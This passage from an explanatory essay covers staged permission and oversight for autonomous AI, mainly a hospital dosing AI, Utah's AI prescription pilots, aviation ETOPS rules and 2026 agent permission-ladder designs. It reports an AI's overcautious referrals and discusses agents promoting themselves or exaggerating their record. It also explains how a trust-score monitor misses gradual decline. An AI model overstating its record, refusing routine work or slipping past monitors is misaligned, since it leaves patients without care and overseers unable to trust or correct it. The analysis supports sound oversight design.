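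Koopman, the engineer who rejects a single weighted total of harm, also objects to introducing self-driving cars this way. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that it exposes other road users to undue risk, whether the rollout relies only on clean test miles or starts from an argument that the car is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in phased releases of software updates.

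Patients in the first month are safe only if the hospital's prior confidence in the AI is justified, and nothing that happens during that month can protect them. If the AI makes 1,500 overrides that month and kills an average of one patient per 1,500, there is still a 37% chance that the month passes without a death. Later patients benefit from evidence that the first ones supplied at their own risk, perhaps without knowing it.

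Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions of their paper but don't answer him directly. They defend gradual deployment as the only sure way to collect evidence of extreme levels of safety, because nobody can verify those levels before a system is in wide use. They add that calculating the horizon at least keeps the risk within a chosen limit.

Aviation may already grant permission in stages. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that an airliner type may make 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000. They suggest that certifiers in effect need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. To test whether this reasoning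 holds numerically, they propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of the faults those checks look for.

The aviation example only partly answers Koopman, because the most critical airliner software must meet 71 assurance objectives before its first commercial flight. That gives certifiers some basis for a high prior, and an AI trained on patient charts has no equivalent. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. For the dosing AI, this could mean that some weeks without a death are not enough, and the hospital expands the AI's permissions only after the safety case has survived new attempts to refute it. The hospital could still use the confidence horizon to cap how fast it does so.

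### Utah's prescription pilots

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah has waived the requirements for a few companies, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

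Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs but may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Accounts differ on how long doctors must check its work. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. But the contract that Utah and Doctronic signed in October 2025 requires review for the first 250 patients in total (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

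Nolla's AI issues new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of skin treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's stages in October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| Oversight | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before the AI issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
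| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

By the rule of three, 100 cases without a failure put the failure rate below about 3%, 250 below 1.2% and 500 below 0.6%. For a skin cream, whose worst effects are usually mild, 3% may be good enough. Doctronic's list is harder to defend, because it has at least nine classes of drug and includes blood thinners such as apixaban. If the 250 patients were spread evenly, each drug would have little more than one. Reviewing 250 patients for each class would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

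Because a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients, those patients' outcomes also provide little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The stage does measure how often physicians disagree with the AI.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

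Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disagreements, and that at least one of the two physicians supported the AI in 97% of cases. That figure is generous because a second opinion on the disagreements alone can only raise the AI's score, whereas a second look at the approved renewals might have lowered it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

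When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, it doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. Slides for the state medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, and that the risks in the disputed cases were generally mild. If physicians themselves differ on about one renewal in ten, more comparisons of this kind can't show whether the AI is better or worse than they are. The state would have to track patients' outcomes to find out.

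Before the pilot, Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, though its diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's founders were among the study's authors. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. The drop from 99.2% to 91% in the pilot therefore shows that the AI's record on the first task was a poor guide to its performance on the second, not that the AI got worse.

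The referrals could cause a similar problem. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious after the closely checked stages, the AI will start approving the kind of case it used to refer, and its record won't cover those cases.

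The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state says the AI must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves up, and seven months into the partnership it was still at the first stage. So reaching the 250 does not automatically move the AI to the next stage, but without a pass mark, nobody can say in advance what result would keep it where it is.

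The last stage also has no limit on the number of patients. Suppose all 1,000 patients in the middle stage avoid serious harm. Someone who was 92% confident beforehand that the AI has no dangerous fault could then be 95% confident that the next 5,000 patients would also avoid serious harm, while someone who started at 50% could be that confident about only the next 200. Sampling would help catch common errors after that, but if the AI wrongly renewed 1 prescription in 100, a 5% sample would include only one in 20 of those mistakes.

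### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

For decades, aviation regulators have relaxed a fixed rule in response to a track record. Under 14 CFR 121.161, an American airline may not normally fly a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at the plane's speed on one engine. The FAA can extend this limit to 120 minutes, 180 minutes or longer under rules called ETOPS.

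The record that matters is how often engines shut down in flight. Appendix K to 14 CFR Part 25 lets a manufacturer qualify an aircraft through service experience, normally after at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. An aircraft with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours would just meet the limit for 180 minutes. (The limit applies to the observed rate. The 95% confidence bound would be about twice as high.)

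Once an airline has permission, 14 CFR 121.374 requires it to keep monitoring its own rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. It must look for common causes if the rate over 12 months exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.03 for most flights up to 180 minutes, or 0.02 beyond that. It has 30 days to report what it found and what it did. Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically end the permission. This is reasonable because an airline that flies 100,000 engine-hours a year with a true rate of 0.02 would still exceed 0.03 by chance in about one year in seven.

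This works for engines because a shutdown is a near miss that happens often enough to measure, and because an engine runs in much the same way over land and over water. Hours flown on short routes are therefore good evidence of how an engine will perform on long ones. Both engines could still fail for the same reason, so 14 CFR 121.374 also restricts work on both during the same maintenance visit.

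The dosing AI has no comparable record of relevant hours, because cases in which it follows the table provide little evidence about its overrides. But the hospital could still set one limit on near misses for earning permission to override and another for reviewing that permission.

### Asking a person to approve the exception

An AI can also be allowed to propose breaking a rule that doesn't fit the situation, but not to break it on its own. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars, and Section 1e applies this approach to traffic rules. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. The car must put itself into a minimal-risk state, for example by stopping with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether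 to approve the manoeuvre.

The car needs a human supervisor's approval to depart from the traffic rules, but it must refuse an order if it recognises that the manoeuvre would endanger someone. It must then stay in, or return to, a minimal-risk state.

*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes something similar for hospitals. When the AI's recommendation conflicts with a mandatory protocol, the system compares the calculated risk with a threshold that each hospital sets. If the risk is above the threshold, the system stops making automatic decisions and passes the conflict to a clinical supervisor. If the risk is below it, the system suppresses its recommendation. The framework is a conceptual design and has no results from patients.

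A hospital that adopts this should log the suppressed recommendations. Otherwise it will never learn whether the threshold is too high.

Approval suits the dosing AI because a change to the drip can usually wait a few minutes. Reviewing 50 proposed overrides a day at five minutes each would take a pharmacist about four hours a day, and would give the hospital 50 judged cases a day before the AI acts alone. But people also approve bad proposals. The clinicians in Kenya followed more than half of the model's harmful advice. The hospital can measure how often this happens by having a second pharmacist judge some of the cases without seeing the AI's proposal.

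Requiring approval is less useful when waiting is dangerous. A self-driving car that stops in a freeway lane to ask for help may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. The organisation then has to either let the AI act without approval on a narrow class of exceptions or keep it out of places where those exceptions arise.

### Permission ladders for software agents

Several designs published in 2026 set out stages of permission for AI agents that do office work, write software or run computer networks. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, describe four. The last column applies them to the ward:

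| Level | What the agent may do | The dosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft actions but never carry them out | Logs the rate it would have set |
| Assist | Act after a person approves each draft | Asks a pharmacist before each override |
| Autonomous-sampled | Act alone while a person checks a sample | Sets the rate, and a pharmacist reviews some overrides afterwards |
| Full | Act alone, subject to later audits | Sets the rate, and the hospital audits the log |

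Larsen and Moghaddam set a level of autonomy for each skill rather than for the whole agent, so a sales agent may assess new leads with full autonomy but only draft contract terms. In the hospital, a good record with suspect blood samples therefore shouldn't earn the AI permission to raise drip rates. Some sensitive actions need a person's approval at every level. Larsen and Moghaddam have not tested the scheme, and in most cases they don't say how a skill's results should raise or lower its level.

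Other schemes set more detailed conditions for promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence at a particular skill and a recorded human authorisation. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, requires good results over a minimum period on measures such as how often the system has to undo the agent's changes. At the top level, the agent may refine its own operating procedures. In the hospital, that would mean letting the AI rewrite the dosing table, a much larger permission than departing from it for one patient.

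*Soei* (2026) sets levels of permission for agents that write software. Before an agent may work without approval at each step, every claim it makes about its work must be verified or openly flagged. To release software unattended, it also needs signed records of where each piece came from and a log that others can replay. The agent automatically loses its level if a measure passes its limit in new tests or real use, for instance after a model upgrade.

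These designs broadly agree that the agent must not promote itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent may not decide which of its own results count, and that promotion should rest on sources such as protected logs, hidden tests and human review. The paper doesn't require those sources to come from a separate organisation, so its rules protect the hospital from an AI that exaggerates its own record, but not from a developer that exaggerates it.

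Staged permission schemes also tend to make permission easier to lose than to gain, and one test shows how this can go wrong. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a readiness score that combines trust, stability and risk, and uses it to assign one of six levels of authority. The agent moves up a level after three consecutive scores clearly above its current band. It moves down immediately if the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step.

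In 100 simulated runs comparing this rule with others, it cut authority at once when performance collapsed suddenly, while a symmetric rule that needed three low scores took two steps longer. Once performance began to recover, this rule started restoring authority after about 11 steps, compared with about 17 for the symmetric rule.

When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the rule mostly failed, cutting authority in only four runs. On average, agents had more authority than their scores supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the period of decline, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. The rule failed because a gradual decline may include no single drop greater than 0.10. For example, if a score falls from 0.70 to 0.16 in six steps of 0.09, the agent keeps the second-highest level of authority even though its score justifies only the lowest.

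The runs were artificial, and Shihab and colleagues did not calibrate the score against real failures. But the flaw follows from the rule, so it would appear with real data too. A hospital that suspends the AI only after a sudden jump in errors would miss a slow decline. The hospital also needs a test that adds up small changes, such as CUSUM, or a regular check of whether the AI's current results would still qualify it for its current level of permission.

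### Who can withdraw permission, and when

In Utah, granting permission requires more parties to agree than ending it does. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant permission only with the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But under the agreement with Doctronic, either the office or the company can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

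*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) builds this sensible imbalance into software. A person must authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy, but a reduction can be triggered without authorisation by a safety check, a drift detector, a person, or a growing gap between the agent's choices and those of a system running in shadow mode. The paper also proposes regularly testing whether an agent stops a task when a simulation removes the reason for it. For example, the dosing AI should stop adjusting a drip once a simulated doctor has cancelled it.

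The power to withdraw permission is less useful if nobody has agreed when to use it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and complained that the state hadn't consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every decision. It pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and that the state can cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses the safety benchmarks.

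The refusal was reasonable at that stage because a physician could stop each bad renewal. That reason will no longer apply once the AI issues prescriptions before a physician checks them. By then the state will need to know how many errors are too many, which the published benchmarks don't establish. The state had at least shown that it could act on less, by having one drug removed from the list and asking for better checks on patients' records.

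In the hospital, any nurse, doctor or pharmacist should be able to suspend the AI for a patient or a ward, and an automatic monitor should be able to suspend it everywhere. Only the drug committee should be able to restore it. The developer may switch the AI off but shouldn't decide when it comes back, because the developer earns money while it runs. A member of staff who dislikes the AI could suspend it without good reason, and patients would lose useful overrides. The hospital can limit this by requiring a written reason and a prompt review, which is better than making a worried nurse ask for permission first.

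The hospital should write down the triggers before the AI makes its first override:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A death that an override may have caused | Suspend that class of override while reviewers investigate |
| The running test for wrong overrides reaches its limit | Suspend that class of override |
| The pump's log and the AI's log disagree, or a hard limit fails | Suspend all overrides |
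| A new model, laboratory method or group of patients | Return to pharmacist approval for the cases affected |
| The confidence horizon runs out | Permission lapses unless the committee renews it |

The first trigger will sometimes suspend a good AI, because an AI that causes one death per 50,000 overrides will cause a death about every 2.7 years at this hospital. Under the last trigger, someone has to argue for continuing the permission. Utah's agreement does this too, since it expires after 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

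In most of these cases, the hospital should go back to requiring a pharmacist's approval for the AI's proposals instead of switching the AI off. It then still benefits from the good proposals and can keep collecting evidence about the suspected fault. If the logs themselves are unreliable, however, the hospital should use only the table until it knows what happened.

Suspension also has to be practical. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend a rollback drill before a company extends an agent to a second department, and say the first department should be able to return to its old tools the same day. A ward could suspend the AI for one shift every few months to check that staff can still manage the drips safely. If the hospital has cut the pharmacists who used to handle the difficult cases, withdrawing permission may endanger patients too, and the committee will be reluctant to do it.
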